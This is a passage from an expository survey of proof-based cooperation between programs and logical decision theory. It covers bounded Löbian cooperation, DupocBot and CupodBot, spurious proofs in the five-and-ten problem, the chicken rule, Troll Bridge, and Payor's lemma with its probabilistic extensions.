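6. Steps 1 to 5 form one proof of fixed length that covers every large k. Applying it to a particular k adds only a multiple of log k, so the result is shorter than g(k). Ψ(k) therefore does have a proof of at most g(k) symbols.
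7. By step 5, p(k) follows.

Step 4 requires g(k) to be small enough for the checking to fit below k, and step 6 requires it to be large enough for the proof of Ψ(k) to fit within it. The proofs are nested only one level deep because step 3 checks one short proof once.

The published version of this proof had a gap. Levine reports that the language model GPT-5.6 Sol found it in 2026 while auditing a list of open problems, and that Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis that July. According to Levine, the theorem requires "internal domination". This appears to mean that the comparisons of length in steps like 4 and 6 must be provable in the proof system, not just true, because the whole argument takes place inside it. When the limit is k and the work of checking a proof grows polynomially, these comparisons are elementary arithmetic.

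### DupocBot and its partners

Let p(k) be the statement that DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, both programs find it and cooperate, so p(k) is true. The system can verify this implication from the code, which is all that the theorem requires. So for large k, p(k) has a proof whose length grows only like log k. Both programs find this proof and cooperate, and each gets 2 points.

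Critch's original work also covers programs with different code and different limits. Each program must always cooperate when it finds the proof, and it must extend its search by an allowance that grows with the length of its opponent's code. The allowance leaves room for a proof that mentions the opponent's limit. If the effort of checking a proof grows linearly with the proof's length, an allowance of seven times the square of the opponent's code length is enough. Any two such programs cooperate once both limits exceed a threshold that depends on the pair. This result uses the bounded theorem, so it also requires the corrected hypothesis.

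### A complete system, checked by computer

Critch's theorem applies to any proof system that meets its conditions, but he gave only a rough argument that realistic systems have a linear checking cost. In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues fully specified one system, S, and proved the properties they needed. S is Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols for the two acts, and the length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. They proved that the checking cost is at most a polynomial of degree 16. They didn't show that it is linear, but the polynomial bound is enough because the Löbian argument only requires checking proofs that are very short compared with k. They also didn't need abbreviations.

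They wrote the whole framework in Lean, the proof-checking language that Berns had used for modal agents without a limit on proof length. The new formalization of S runs to about 159,000 lines, and language models wrote most of it over about two months. A reader needs to agree that ten basic definitions and the underlying logic library express what they are supposed to, but doesn't need to trust the models. About 96,000 of the lines deal with the bound on the resources needed for checking, which Critch had covered in a paragraph.

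### Swapping cooperation and defection

CupodBot(k) cooperates unless it proves, within the same limit on proof length as DupocBot(k), that its opponent defects. Its code is that of DupocBot(k) with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged throughout.

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when a DupocBot meets a CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they left the question open. They pointed out that the two programs being mirror images doesn't prove that they act in opposite ways, because exchanging the acts in the programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker. If the system represents cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, for instance, a fact about one act might have a shorter proof than the corresponding fact about the other.

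Duclaux and colleagues designed S to have no such bias. An axiom states that one of the two act symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Their argument then goes as follows:

1. Take any proof in S and exchange the two act symbols throughout. The axioms of Peano Arithmetic don't contain these symbols, and S includes the special axiom in both orders. The result is therefore a valid proof of the exchanged statement, with exactly the same number of symbols.
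2. The exchange also has to turn statements about a program into statements about its mirror image. Arithmetic refers to programs by number, and an ordinary numeral would stay the same. Duclaux and colleagues therefore name each program with an expression that contains the act symbols and gives the mirror image's number when they trade places.
3. A program's search therefore succeeds exactly when its mirror image's search does. If mirror images take the place of both programs in a match, both acts flip.
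4. Apply this to DupocBot against CupodBot. The mirrored match is CupodBot against DupocBot, which is the same match with the seats exchanged. CupodBot's act must therefore be the opposite of DupocBot's.
5. DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates, because S is sound and DupocBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent does.

So DupocBot defects and gets 3 points, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. This holds for every k. Each program searches for a proof of a true statement, since CupodBot does cooperate and DupocBot does defect, but neither finds one within its limit.

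Strictly, this answers the question only for the proof system S. Critch and colleagues didn't specify their proof system, and step 1 doesn't work as written in one that fixes cooperation as 1. A different answer there would be surprising, because calculating level by level, as for modal agents, gives the same outcome for the versions without a limit on proof length.

### An exercise with the wrong answer

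Critch and colleagues also described DIMCID, an agent meant to defect against opponents that would exploit it. DIMCID searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" and defects if it finds one. In an exercise marked "easy", they stated that DIMCID and CooperateBot cooperate with each other.

Duclaux and colleagues proved that for large k, DIMCID defects against every program, including CooperateBot, which gets 0 points instead of 2. In logic, an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. Adding a few symbols to a proof that DIMCID defects therefore turns it into a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", whatever the opponent does. DIMCID defects if it finds that proof, so if there is a short enough proof that DIMCID defects, it defects. By the bounded theorem, it follows that DIMCID does defect.

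This also settles another open problem from Critch and colleagues, the outcome of DupocBot against DIMCID. DIMCID defects, so there is no proof that it cooperates, and DupocBot defects too.

### Proving that a search has failed

Two DupocBots cooperate because their proof searches succeed. It can be much harder to prove that a partner will cooperate if that partner does so only because some proof search fails.

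Duclaux and colleagues show why with a program that searches for a proof in S, at most k symbols long, that the program defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, the program would cooperate and S would have proved something false. So no such proof exists, and the program defects. S can prove that the program defects, but only with a proof longer than k symbols.

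The same difficulty arises with a more ordinary opponent. DBot runs its opponent's program against DefectBot and then does the opposite. DupocBot defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with DupocBot. But to cooperate in return, DupocBot needs a proof of at most k symbols that its own search, with the same limit, fails against DefectBot. The two programs cooperate if such a proof exists; otherwise, DupocBot defects while DBot cooperates.

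Nobody knows which is right. The answer is related to how many symbols S needs to prove that none of its proofs of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. S can prove this for any particular n, since there are only finitely many proofs to check. Friedman and Pudlák showed that the proof needs at least nᵋ symbols, for some ε above zero, but it is an open problem whether about n symbols are enough. Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 pairings they studied among twelve programs. The other nine depend on questions of this kind.

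PrudentBot has the same problem. Critch and colleagues asked whether it has a version with limited proof length, and Duclaux and colleagues wrote one. Their version defects against CooperateBot, as intended, but whether it cooperates with DupocBot, or even with a copy of itself, depends on whether proofs of failure fit within the length limit k.

Barasz and colleagues avoided the difficulty by letting PrudentBot use a stronger system, PA+1, for its DefectBot test. The new PrudentBot, which Duclaux and colleagues analysed, uses S for both tests. If a different version's DefectBot test could also assume that S is consistent, there would be a short proof that DupocBot defects against DefectBot.

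### How large k must be

The theorems establish that two DupocBots cooperate when k is above some threshold, but nobody has calculated that threshold for a standard system. In step 4 of Critch's argument, it depends heavily on how many symbols it takes to check a proof. If g(k) is (log₂ k)² and we ignore every other contribution to the proof's length, a check that takes 100 symbols for each symbol of the original proof needs fewer than k symbols once k passes about 21,000. If checking a proof of n symbols takes n¹⁶ symbols, k has to exceed 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷.

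Neither figure estimates the real threshold. The polynomial of degree 16 is an upper bound, and checking may take far fewer steps. The fixed part of the proof could also matter more than the part that grows with k. Levine lists the problem as open and suggests starting with two specific programs in a weak proof system and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate. Critch and colleagues would like the software that computes how modal agents play each other to report the proof lengths as well.

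Even a small k could be too large for a simple search. Critch and colleagues' sample code tries every text in alphabetical order, using 100 printable characters, and there are 10⁸⁰ texts of 40 characters. The theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, though, so a program can try promising proofs first. If the first text it tries is the right proof, it cooperates in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjectured that two DupocBots using theorem-proving software could cooperate on a retail computer. Duclaux and colleagues call the full search computationally impractical, and they proved their outcomes without running the programs.

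A good search order helps most when the partner is an exact copy, since a designer could work out the proof in advance and have the program check it first. With an unfamiliar partner, the program has to find a proof that fits the partner's code. Against DefectBot no proof exists, so DupocBot must check every text of up to k symbols, in any order, before it can defect. A program could instead stop searching after a fixed time, but the theorem would then apply only if its partner could prove that the search finds the right proof before time runs out.

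## Choosing acts by proving what they imply

FairBot and DupocBot can play only the prisoner's dilemma. Their designers decided that each program should look for a proof that its partner cooperates, and cooperate if it finds one. A more general agent would start from a description of its situation and work out for itself what to prove.

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, describes a procedure of this kind, which he devised with Vladimir Nesov. The agent, A, has the source code of a program U that computes its utility. U runs A somewhere inside it, possibly more than once. Apart from a safeguard that comes later in this section, the agent does two things:

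1. For each act, it looks for a utility u such that PA proves "if A takes this act, U returns u".
2. It takes the act with the highest proven utility.

These searches have no length limit, so Slepnev gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether PA proves a given statement.

In the twin game with exact copies, U runs A twice and looks up the payoff. PA can prove from this code, without any analysis of A, that the agent scores 2 if A cooperates and 1 if A defects, so the agent cooperates. This proof doesn't use Löb's theorem. The second copy can be written in another programming language, as long as PA can prove that the two programs give the same output.

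*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) applies the idea to whole policies and calls the result proof-based UDT. The agent supposes that its procedure outputs a certain policy, as an updateless agent does, and proves what follows, as FairBot does. It needs no probabilities for its own choice, and an ordinary logical "if … then" replaces the counterfactual that FDT leaves undefined. The designer doesn't have to specify where the agent's copies are, because any proof about the outcome must account for them.

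However, the agent can compare only what it can prove. It gets stuck if the outcome depends on chance, or if PA is too weak to predict the other agents. Being good at prediction can also hurt it. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev, an agent and a human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. Each gets the number of dollars they wrote if the two numbers sum to 10 or less, and nothing otherwise. A human who has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor writes 9. The agent foresees this and settles for 1.

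### Partners with different code

Two agents with different programs can't assume that their outputs match. LaVictoire (2012), in *Decision Theories*, imagines such agents as entrants in a tournament where programs read each other's code. A later part of the series, *Formalizing Timeless Decision Theory*, shows how two of them might cooperate. (Timeless decision theory is Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT.)

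The prisoner's dilemma allows four simple rules for responding to a partner's predicted act: always cooperate, always defect, copy the act, or do the opposite. LaVictoire's agent works out how a simple program following each rule would score against the partner and picks the rule with the highest score. It then tries to prove that the partner's act against the agent itself would earn the agent at least that score. If it succeeds, it does what the simple program following the chosen rule would do.

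When two such agents, X and Y, meet, the copying rule earns 2 points and no other rule earns more. Each agent then only has to prove that the other will cooperate. If PA proves that Y cooperates, X's check succeeds and X cooperates. PA can verify this from X's code, so it also proves that X cooperates. Y's check then succeeds, and Y cooperates. A proof that Y cooperates would therefore make Y cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

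An earlier version of the agent considered only the two constant rules, and it defected against its own copies. Each copy found that the other would defect against both a constant cooperator and a constant defector, so defecting looked best.

LaVictoire warns that the main result is flawed as written, though he later found a fix. In a footnote that he credits to Nesov, he suggests using an oracle or a bound on proof length, because otherwise the agent can't tell that no proof exists. Another problem is that if X and Y prefer different deals, they reach none, even if each would have accepted a compromise.

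The plain procedure, which takes the act with the highest proven utility, has more trouble with an unfamiliar partner. To predict a partner that uses this procedure, PA would have to prove that the partner finds no proof that defecting brings 3 points, but PA can't prove that a search for PA proofs fails. A comment on Slepnev's post says that the known solutions for different programs work only because they favour one outcome in advance, as Löbian cooperation does.

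### Five dollars or ten

An "if … then" statement with a false first part led DIMCID to defect against everyone, and such a statement can mislead this agent too. If the agent proves that it won't take an act, it can also prove that the act would bring any utility whatever.

The standard example is the five-and-ten problem. An agent may take either $5 or $10, and it can read both its own code and the code that pays it. Suppose it somehow proves that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. It then takes the $5. Since it doesn't take the $10, the conditional it proved is true.

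Benson-Tilsen (2014) shows in *UDT with Known Search Order* how Löb's theorem can produce such a proof. For each act, the agent tries possible utilities in a fixed order and stops at the first one that PA proves the act implies. Suppose the agent tries utility 5 first for taking the $5 and utility 0 first for taking the $10, and that PA can verify this from the agent's code.

1. PA proves that the agent gets 5 if it takes the $5, so the agent records 5 for that act.
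2. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the $5.
3. Then PA also proves that the agent doesn't take the $10, and hence that it gets 0 if it takes the $10.
4. The agent tries 0 first for the $10, so it records 0 and never gets as far as 10.
5. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5.
6. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves that if "the agent takes the $5" is provable, the agent takes the $5.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes the $5.

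PA is sound, so the agent does take the $5. It has made no logical error, and everything it has proved is true.

Twins can fail in the same way. If PA proves that their shared procedure defects, it also proves that cooperating would bring 0 points. With an unlucky search order, each twin then compares this 0 with the 1 point from mutual defection and defects. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that they defect, and each gets 1 point even though they know they are exact copies.

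In a discussion of *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), Demski compares the agent to a person who knows that she will take the $10. If she tries to imagine taking the $5, she may conclude something absurd, such as that she would have to be blind. This is harmless because she takes the $10 anyway. The agent's absurd belief is about the better option, so the agent rejects that option and never finds out that the belief is absurd.

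Steps 1 and 4 require the agent to know its own search order. If they didn't, the same argument would also prove in PA that the agent takes the $10, which would be a contradiction. Benson-Tilsen works out which orders cause the failure. With two acts and no ties, the agent takes the $5 if the first utility it tries for the $10 is lower than both 5 and the first utility it tries for the $5.

The agent won't always find the genuine proof first. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev 2012) gives a counterexample in which act 1 yields 5 and act 2 yields 10. Let X be the statement that act 1 yields 5 and any other act yields at most 5. A separate program searches for a proof of X and passes the first one it finds to the agent, which acts on the proof if it is valid. If X is provable, the agent takes act 1 and gets 5, and the claim about other acts is true because the agent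 doesn't take them. So if X is provable, X is true. By Löb's theorem, X is therefore provable, and the agent takes act 1.

Slepnev thinks this could also happen by accident. If the payoff of 10 comes at the end of a long calculation, the genuine proof has to include that calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it. An agent that starts with the acts likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious proof first.

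Forbidding the agent to prove what it will do doesn't work either. LaVictoire points out that a statement can refer to the agent's output indirectly, through a numerical code, and that the agent can't recognise every such code.

### Playing chicken

Nesov's safeguard is the chicken rule. If PA proves that the agent won't take some act, the agent takes that act immediately, before comparing any utilities.

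Since PA is sound, this never happens. In the twin game, PA proves that cooperating brings 2. If it also proved that cooperating brings 0, it would have proved that the agent doesn't cooperate. The chicken rule would then make the agent cooperate, and PA would have proved something false. So 2 is the only utility that PA proves for cooperating. By the same argument, 1 is the only utility it proves for defecting, so the twins cooperate. In the five-and-ten problem, a proof that the agent takes the $5 would make it take the $10, so step 5 fails and Löb's theorem can't be applied.

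Searching in the right order has the same effect. Suppose the agent tries the highest possible utility first for every act. If it can prove that it won't take some act, it can also prove that taking the act implies the highest utility, so it takes the act. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for his agents, this is the only search order that guarantees the best act whatever the payoffs are. Soares and Fallenstein's agent already checks outcomes from best to worst, so it needs no separate rule.

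This protection covers only the agent's reasoning about itself. Suppose someone uses the same method to find the best choice for a program that always picks the worst of three options. PA proves that the program never picks the middle option, and therefore that picking it would bring the best outcome. The method may then recommend the middle option.

The chicken rule keeps the agent from proving what it will do, much as an updateless agent must stay uncertain about its own policy. Benson-Tilsen finds it unsatisfying that the agent deliberately sabotages its self-knowledge, and says it is unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule.

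The rule also assumes that the agent's prover derives every consequence of what it has proved. Garrabrant points out that a less thorough prover might miss "I take the $5" but prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2". That proof wouldn't trigger the rule, but it could still complete the Löbian argument.

Such safeguards can also fail when the agent has a twin. A commenter had proposed giving every act an infinitesimal probability, so that the agent could never be certain of its choice. Garrabrant replied with an example in which two copies of an agent each choose $5 or $10 and get nothing if their choices differ. Even if the agent disregards proofs about its own act, it might prove that its twin takes the $5 and conclude that taking the $10 would get it nothing. The commenter answered that the twin would have the same tiny chance of doing otherwise, so no such proof would exist. The chicken rule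 handles this case if the agent's proof search is thorough, because a proof about an exact copy's act leads directly to a proof about the agent's own.

### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a problem in which the chicken rule itself causes the failure. An agent can cross a bridge for 10 points or stay where it is for 5. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets 0. Bad reasons include exploration, the chicken rule and an inconsistency in PA.

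Eisenstat's original version, *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, has no troll. Garrabrant had conjectured that proof lengths could show which counterfactuals are genuine. In the counterexample, crossing pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10.

Reasoning inside PA, suppose that the agent crosses. Then its search succeeded, so PA proves that crossing pays 10. PA can verify that the search succeeded, so it also proves that the agent crosses. PA therefore proves that the agent gets 10. Since the agent can get 10 only if PA is consistent, PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that, so PA is inconsistent and crossing pays 0.

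The agent stays. That is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs, since it can't prove that PA is consistent. But its certainty that crossing would bring 0 is strange, because crossing a bridge can't make arithmetic inconsistent.

*Troll Bridge*, which presents Eisenstat's results as a story, shows that an EDT agent still stays if it is certain of everything PA proves, although weighing probabilities ought to help it do better. If the agent gives probability r to the troll destroying the bridge, crossing is worth 10(1 − r), which is more than 5 whenever r is below one half. Suppose that the agent explores occasionally and follows the chicken rule.

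1. Suppose PA proves that crossing pays 0.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent believes what PA proves, so it values crossing at 0 and staying at 5. It can't have crossed because crossing looked better. Either it was exploring, or it was following the chicken rule, or PA is inconsistent.
4. In each case the troll destroys the bridge, so crossing pays 0.
5. Therefore, if PA proves that crossing pays 0, crossing pays 0. PA can verify this argument.
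6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing pays 0.

The agent then crosses only while exploring, and every time it does, the troll destroys the bridge. Otherwise it stays, however small the loss from a destroyed bridge would be. Even if that outcome left it with 4.99 points instead of 0, the agent would refuse to risk a hundredth of a point for a gain of 5.

The troll punishes exploration, which may seem unfair because exploring is how an agent would normally learn that a bridge is safe. *Troll Bridge* argues that exploration is closely related to the chicken rule. One can weaken the rule from "take an act if you prove you won't" to "take an act if you give it a probability of zero", and then to "take an act if its probability is below ε". Logical inductors explore using this last rule, and taking the act at random with probability ε has much the same effect.

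Even after crossing for a long time and earning 10 points on each crossing, an agent that uses a logical inductor may find the Löbian proof and stop. A reinforcement learner that does no logical reasoning can keep crossing if it starts with a high enough estimate of the reward for crossing. If it starts with a low estimate, it may never learn to cross, because it crosses only while exploring. The Löbian argument, by contrast, applies to a logical agent whatever its initial beliefs about the bridge.

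### Why choosing early doesn't help

In muggings that use digits of π, a designer can make the agent pay more often by slowing the growth of f(n), the length of the early stage. Demski argues that this doesn't work for Troll Bridge. The argument is the same as before, except that in step 3 staying ranks above crossing under the early beliefs. A single proof covers every sufficiently large n, so the early stage eventually finds it if f keeps growing.

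If the proof takes 1,000 steps to find and f(n) = log₂ n, the agent stops crossing once n reaches 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. That is late enough for any practical purpose, but until then the agent also chooses its policies in every other problem after fewer than 1,000 steps of thought.

Demski hadn't checked the proof in detail, and Paul Christiano, one of Barasz's co-authors, doubted it. Christiano warned that the phrase "sufficiently large" and the use of Löb's theorem both needed great care. He suggested considering what happens when a trader that starts with 90% of the wealth in the inductor's market tries hard to get the agent to cross.

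Demski replied that the answer might depend on how the market treats proofs. If the price of a statement jumps to 100% as soon as a proof appears, a trader betting on the bridge loses its influence immediately, which supports step 3. Other logical inductors come to believe proved statements quickly but not immediately. Demski said he would be surprised if this changed the result, but he could see how it might block the proof and agreed that it needed checking. *Troll Bridge* later asserts that agents using logical inductors stop crossing, but omits the proof. The case against early policy choice is therefore less secure than the result for agents that believe everything PA proves.

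### Proofs that make themselves true

The same inference makes two FairBots cooperate and keeps the agent off the bridge. A proof that the FairBots cooperate would make them cooperate. Similarly, a proof that crossing is disastrous would leave the agent with only bad reasons to cross, which would make crossing disastrous. Löb's theorem establishes both conclusions from these conditionals, regardless of whether the result is good for the agent. FairBot's designer could choose a rule whose self-fulfilling proof leads to a good outcome, but a general procedure has to handle whatever self-fulfilling proofs its situation allows.

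A commenter on *Troll Bridge* thought it was sane for the agent to reason that if it crosses, it must have proved its own consistency, so it must be inconsistent and had better not cross. The reply was an analogy to chess, where a player has to work out where a move leads before she can call it foolish. If she assumes that only a bad player would make the move, and that a bad player would then lose, she rejects it without examining it. Eisenstat's diagnosis is similar. The proof search causes the agent to cross, but the argument runs backward from the crossing to what the search must have found.

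The comparison with chess is persuasive for the agent that weighs probabilities, since it has no independent reason to be certain of disaster. The agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that the bridge is safe, so the comparison is less persuasive there.

Simply dropping the chicken rule would bring back spurious proofs of the five-and-ten kind, which *Troll Bridge* describes as much more common. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski still thinks that the utility an agent expects from an act should equal the conditional expectation of utility given that act, but he suggests calculating the two separately, so that they could agree in real situations and differ in hypothetical ones like Troll Bridge. He had not yet constructed an agent that does this.

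## Handshakes between agents that are uncertain

FairBot and agents based on it act only on what they can prove. Most agents are less certain about their partners, so it would be useful if they could rely on a high probability of cooperation instead of a proof.

Löbian cooperation can work when agents are uncertain only about how random bits will fall. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that cooperates with probability r if it finds a proof that its partner cooperates with probability at least r. Two copies with a large enough limit on proof length both find the proof. The probability that both cooperate is then at least 2r − 1, or r² if their random bits are independent. With r = 0.9, that is 80% or 81%. But these programs still prove everything they rely on about each other's code. Cooperation is much harder to achieve when agents have only a high probability in place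 of a proof.

### Trust without belief

Demski (2025), in *Comparing Payor & Löb*, names the parts of Löb's theorem, and these names make the difficulty easier to see. Let x be the statement that both twins cooperate.

| Term | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | x | Both twins cooperate |
| Belief | □x | There is a proof that both cooperate |
| Reliability | □x → x | If there is a proof that both cooperate, both do |
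| Trust | □(□x → x) | There is a proof of reliability |

In these terms, Löb's theorem means that trust implies belief. Belief also implies trust, because a proof of x easily gives a proof of any "if … then" statement that ends in x. So trust and belief are equivalent for proofs.

The box can instead mean "the agent gives this a probability above 90%". If the agent gives mutual cooperation, x, a probability of 1% and knows that it does, it can be sure that "if the agent believes x, then x" is true, because the first part is false. The agent then has trust without belief, so Löb's theorem fails. Similarly, a forecaster can be confident that her forecasts are accurate and also think that it almost certainly won't rain.

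The proof of Löb's theorem breaks down at the distribution rule when belief means high probability. Under this rule, an agent that believes a and "if a, then b" also believes b. Suppose someone draws one of ten numbered tickets, and any probability above 85% counts as belief. The agent believes that the ticket isn't number 1 (90%). It also believes that if the ticket isn't number 1, then it is neither 1 nor 2, since only ticket 2 would make this false (90%). But the probability that the ticket is neither 1 nor 2 is only 80%, so the agent doesn't believe the conclusion. As Demski shows in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (2023), if belief means a probability above t, distribution guarantees only that the conclusion has a probability above 2t − 1. Löb's proof uses the rule repeatedly, which weakens the guarantee further.

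The failure also has an advantage, because an agent that works with probabilities can trust its own beliefs without becoming inconsistent. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives Löb's theorem from distribution, iteration, necessitation and self-referential sentences, and shows that many standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow such sentences. For instance, in a logic where everything an agent knows is true, □x → x holds for every x, and Löb's theorem would then make every statement provable.

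### Proof systems that differ slightly

Demski also complains that Löbian cooperation is fragile. An agent that is nearly sure both PA and PA+1 are sound should hardly care which one its partner uses, yet that choice can decide whether they cooperate. For example, the standard PrudentBot defects against a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1.

Ordinary FairBots are less fragile, since they cooperate even when their proof systems contradict each other. Demski's complaint is mainly about the general procedure that looks for the act with the best provable consequences.

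### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a result that leads to the same kind of cooperation with fewer assumptions:

If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

In Demski's terms, if trust provably implies reality, then x is provable. The proof takes six lines:

1. PA proves x → (□x → x). This is a tautology, because if x is true, so is any "if … then" statement that ends in x.
2. PA proves □x → □(□x → x). Necessitation puts a box around step 1, and distribution then divides the box between the two sides.
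3. PA proves □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption.
4. PA proves □x → x. This joins steps 2 and 3.
5. PA proves □(□x → x). This is necessitation applied to step 4.
6. PA proves x. This follows from steps 3 and 5 by modus ponens, the rule that takes "if a, then b" and a to b.

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch (2023) reads the proof as an argument about a group whose members will cooperate if they verify that the group is reliable. Step 4 shows that the group is reliable, step 5 shows that it can verify this, and step 6 concludes that it cooperates.

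The proof uses neither iteration (the rule that leads from □x to □□x) nor the auxiliary sentence L, which refers to its own provability and is central to Löb's proof. For PA, the lemma establishes nothing beyond Löb's theorem, since anyone who has reached step 4 can finish by applying that theorem. The lemma is interesting in settings where some of Löb's assumptions fail.

### A group that checks itself

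Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) applies the lemma to groups. Take three agents, and let A₁, A₂ and A₃ be the statements that each of them cooperates. Let E be the statement that all three do. Each agent has its own proof system, which includes at least PA. Write □₁x for "agent 1's system proves x", and □x for "all three systems prove x". The agents follow these rules:

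- □₁(□E → E) → A₁
- □₂(□E → E) → A₂
- □₃(□E → E) → A₃

If all three systems prove □E → E, all three agents cooperate. The rules together therefore give □(□E → E) → E, which is the assumption of Payor's lemma with E in place of x. So E is provable, and everyone cooperates.

Each agent cooperates if it knows that a shared belief in everyone's cooperation would make everyone cooperate. A commenter on Demski's comparison likened this to an assurance contract, in which people promise to give money to a project if enough others do. Signing such a pledge is easier than donating unconditionally, and if everyone signs, the project gets its money.

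Critch estimates that this route is about three times as efficient as one through Löb's theorem, because it takes roughly 6 lines of logic instead of 18. But the 18 lines include proving Löb's theorem, so a program that already had the theorem in its library would save fewer lines. The comparison also leaves out the limits on proof length that real programs need. When a reader asked about these limits, Critch described a version with short, medium and long proofs but hadn't worked out the lengths precisely.

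Another reader noticed that, oddly, the rules would make an agent cooperate if it could prove that no proof of E exists. □E → E would then be true because □E is false. This does no harm as long as all three agents reason in PA, because PA can't prove that a statement has no proof in PA.

The protection can disappear if the agents use different systems, which Critch's theorem allows. Suppose agent 1 reasons in PA+1, agent 3 reasons in PA, and agent 2 always defects. PA proves that E is false, so PA+1, which assumes that PA is consistent, proves that PA doesn't prove E. Agent 1 therefore proves □E → E and cooperates, and agent 2 exploits it. Differences between the systems don't prevent cooperation when all three agents follow the rules, but a defector can exploit an agent whose system is stronger than its partners' systems.

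*Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (Payor, 2023) gives an even simpler arrangement for two agents. Agent B is a FairBot, so it cooperates if it proves A, the statement that agent A cooperates. Agent A cooperates if it proves □A → B. B's code makes □A → B true, and A can prove this by reading the code, so A cooperates. This is provable too, so B finds a proof of it and cooperates. The argument needs only necessitation, but the two agents follow different rules, so this isn't a strategy for exact copies.

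Payor also extends the idea to groups. Either each member checks what would follow if its own cooperation were provable, or everyone follows a single process that does the checking. He had hoped to get beyond Löb's theorem, but he found at the end of the post that the same method proves the theorem. He later wrote that he thought the constructions were better founded than Löbian ones, though he couldn't yet explain why.

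### Replacing proof with probability

Payor's lemma uses distribution only once, in step 2, and this gives it a chance of surviving uncertainty. Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* works in a language that can talk about the probabilities of its own statements. Let P(x) be the probability of x, and let Bel(x) mean that P(x) is above a threshold t, which lies strictly between 0 and 1. Demski makes two assumptions about the system:

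- If it proves x, it proves P(x) = 1.
- If it proves x → y, it proves P(x) ≤ P(y).

The first gives necessitation, because a probability of 1 is above any threshold. The second gives a weak form of distribution, in which Bel(x) → Bel(y) is provable whenever x → y is.

Ordinary distribution would require only that the agent *believe* x → y. In the ticket example, the agent lost its belief because it was only 90% sure of the "if … then" statement. The agent keeps its belief when that statement is certain, as it is in Payor's proof, where step 1 is a tautology. The other steps carry over unchanged. So if the system proves Bel(Bel(x) → x) → x, it proves x, for any threshold.

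Demski wasn't satisfied that the assumptions were reasonable. Giving every statement a probability of 1 satisfies both of them, but is useless. To rule that out, he would add that a refutable statement has probability 0, and that P(x) + P(y) = P(x and y) + P(x or y). These are ordinary rules of probability, but here they also apply to statements about the probabilities themselves, so a sentence such as "this sentence has a probability below one half" might produce a contradiction. Demski left open whether the combined assumptions are consistent. He conjectured that some version of the lemma holds for many theories of self-referential probability, and called his theorem "very limited evidence" for this.

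### An attempt to use a consistent logic

In *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023), Kumar tried to close the gap with a logic already known to be consistent. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had developed it at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences.

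The logic's central rule is a reflection principle. If the probability of x lies strictly between two fractions, the agent is certain that it does. The troublesome sentence therefore gets a probability of exactly one half, much as the probability that a logical inductor assigns to such a sentence converges to the threshold in the sentence. The agent can be sure that the troublesome sentence's probability is within any margin of one half, but the principle doesn't settle whether it is below one half.

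Each of Kumar's agents follows Critch's group strategy with its own threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The agent with the 0.7 threshold cooperates if it gives a probability above 0.7 to the statement "if E has a probability above 0.9, then E". All three agents use the highest threshold, 0.9, inside the statement. Any probability above 0.9 exceeds every agent's threshold, so the three rules combine as before, and the probabilistic lemma would then make E provable.

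Readers corrected a reversed inequality and an "or" that should have been an "and", but neither error affects the idea. Demski raised a more serious objection to Kumar's assumption that a statement has probability 1 exactly when it is provable, which Kumar used to derive both necessitation and weak distribution. The counterexample is a sentence L that is true exactly when L has a probability below 1. If its probability were below 1, the agent would be certain of that by reflection, and so certain of L. L must therefore have probability 1, even though this makes it false and it is not provable.

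In October 2024 Kumar added a note calling the post's framing "somewhat confused" and asking readers not to take it literally. Kumar still stood by "some of the core intuitions" but did not specify which.

Demski's own theorem still holds, because it assumes the two rules instead of deriving them from this logic. Replacing "provable" with "has probability 1" throughout also saves part of Kumar's argument. The reflection principle then supports both rules, except possibly for a statement whose probability exactly equals the threshold. But the conclusion is then that the agent is *certain* everyone cooperates, and the example of L shows that certainty in this logic can be mistaken.

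A commenter extended the argument to agents that are themselves unreliable. If each of three agents cooperates with a probability above 90% once its condition is met, all three cooperate with a probability above 70%. If the figure for each agent is two thirds instead of 90%, the guaranteed probability that all three cooperate falls to zero. Demski found it interesting that the handshake tolerates unreliable agents at all, but pointed out that its conclusion is about the agents' estimates. If those estimates are poor, the agents may not cooperate.

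### Trust comes too easily

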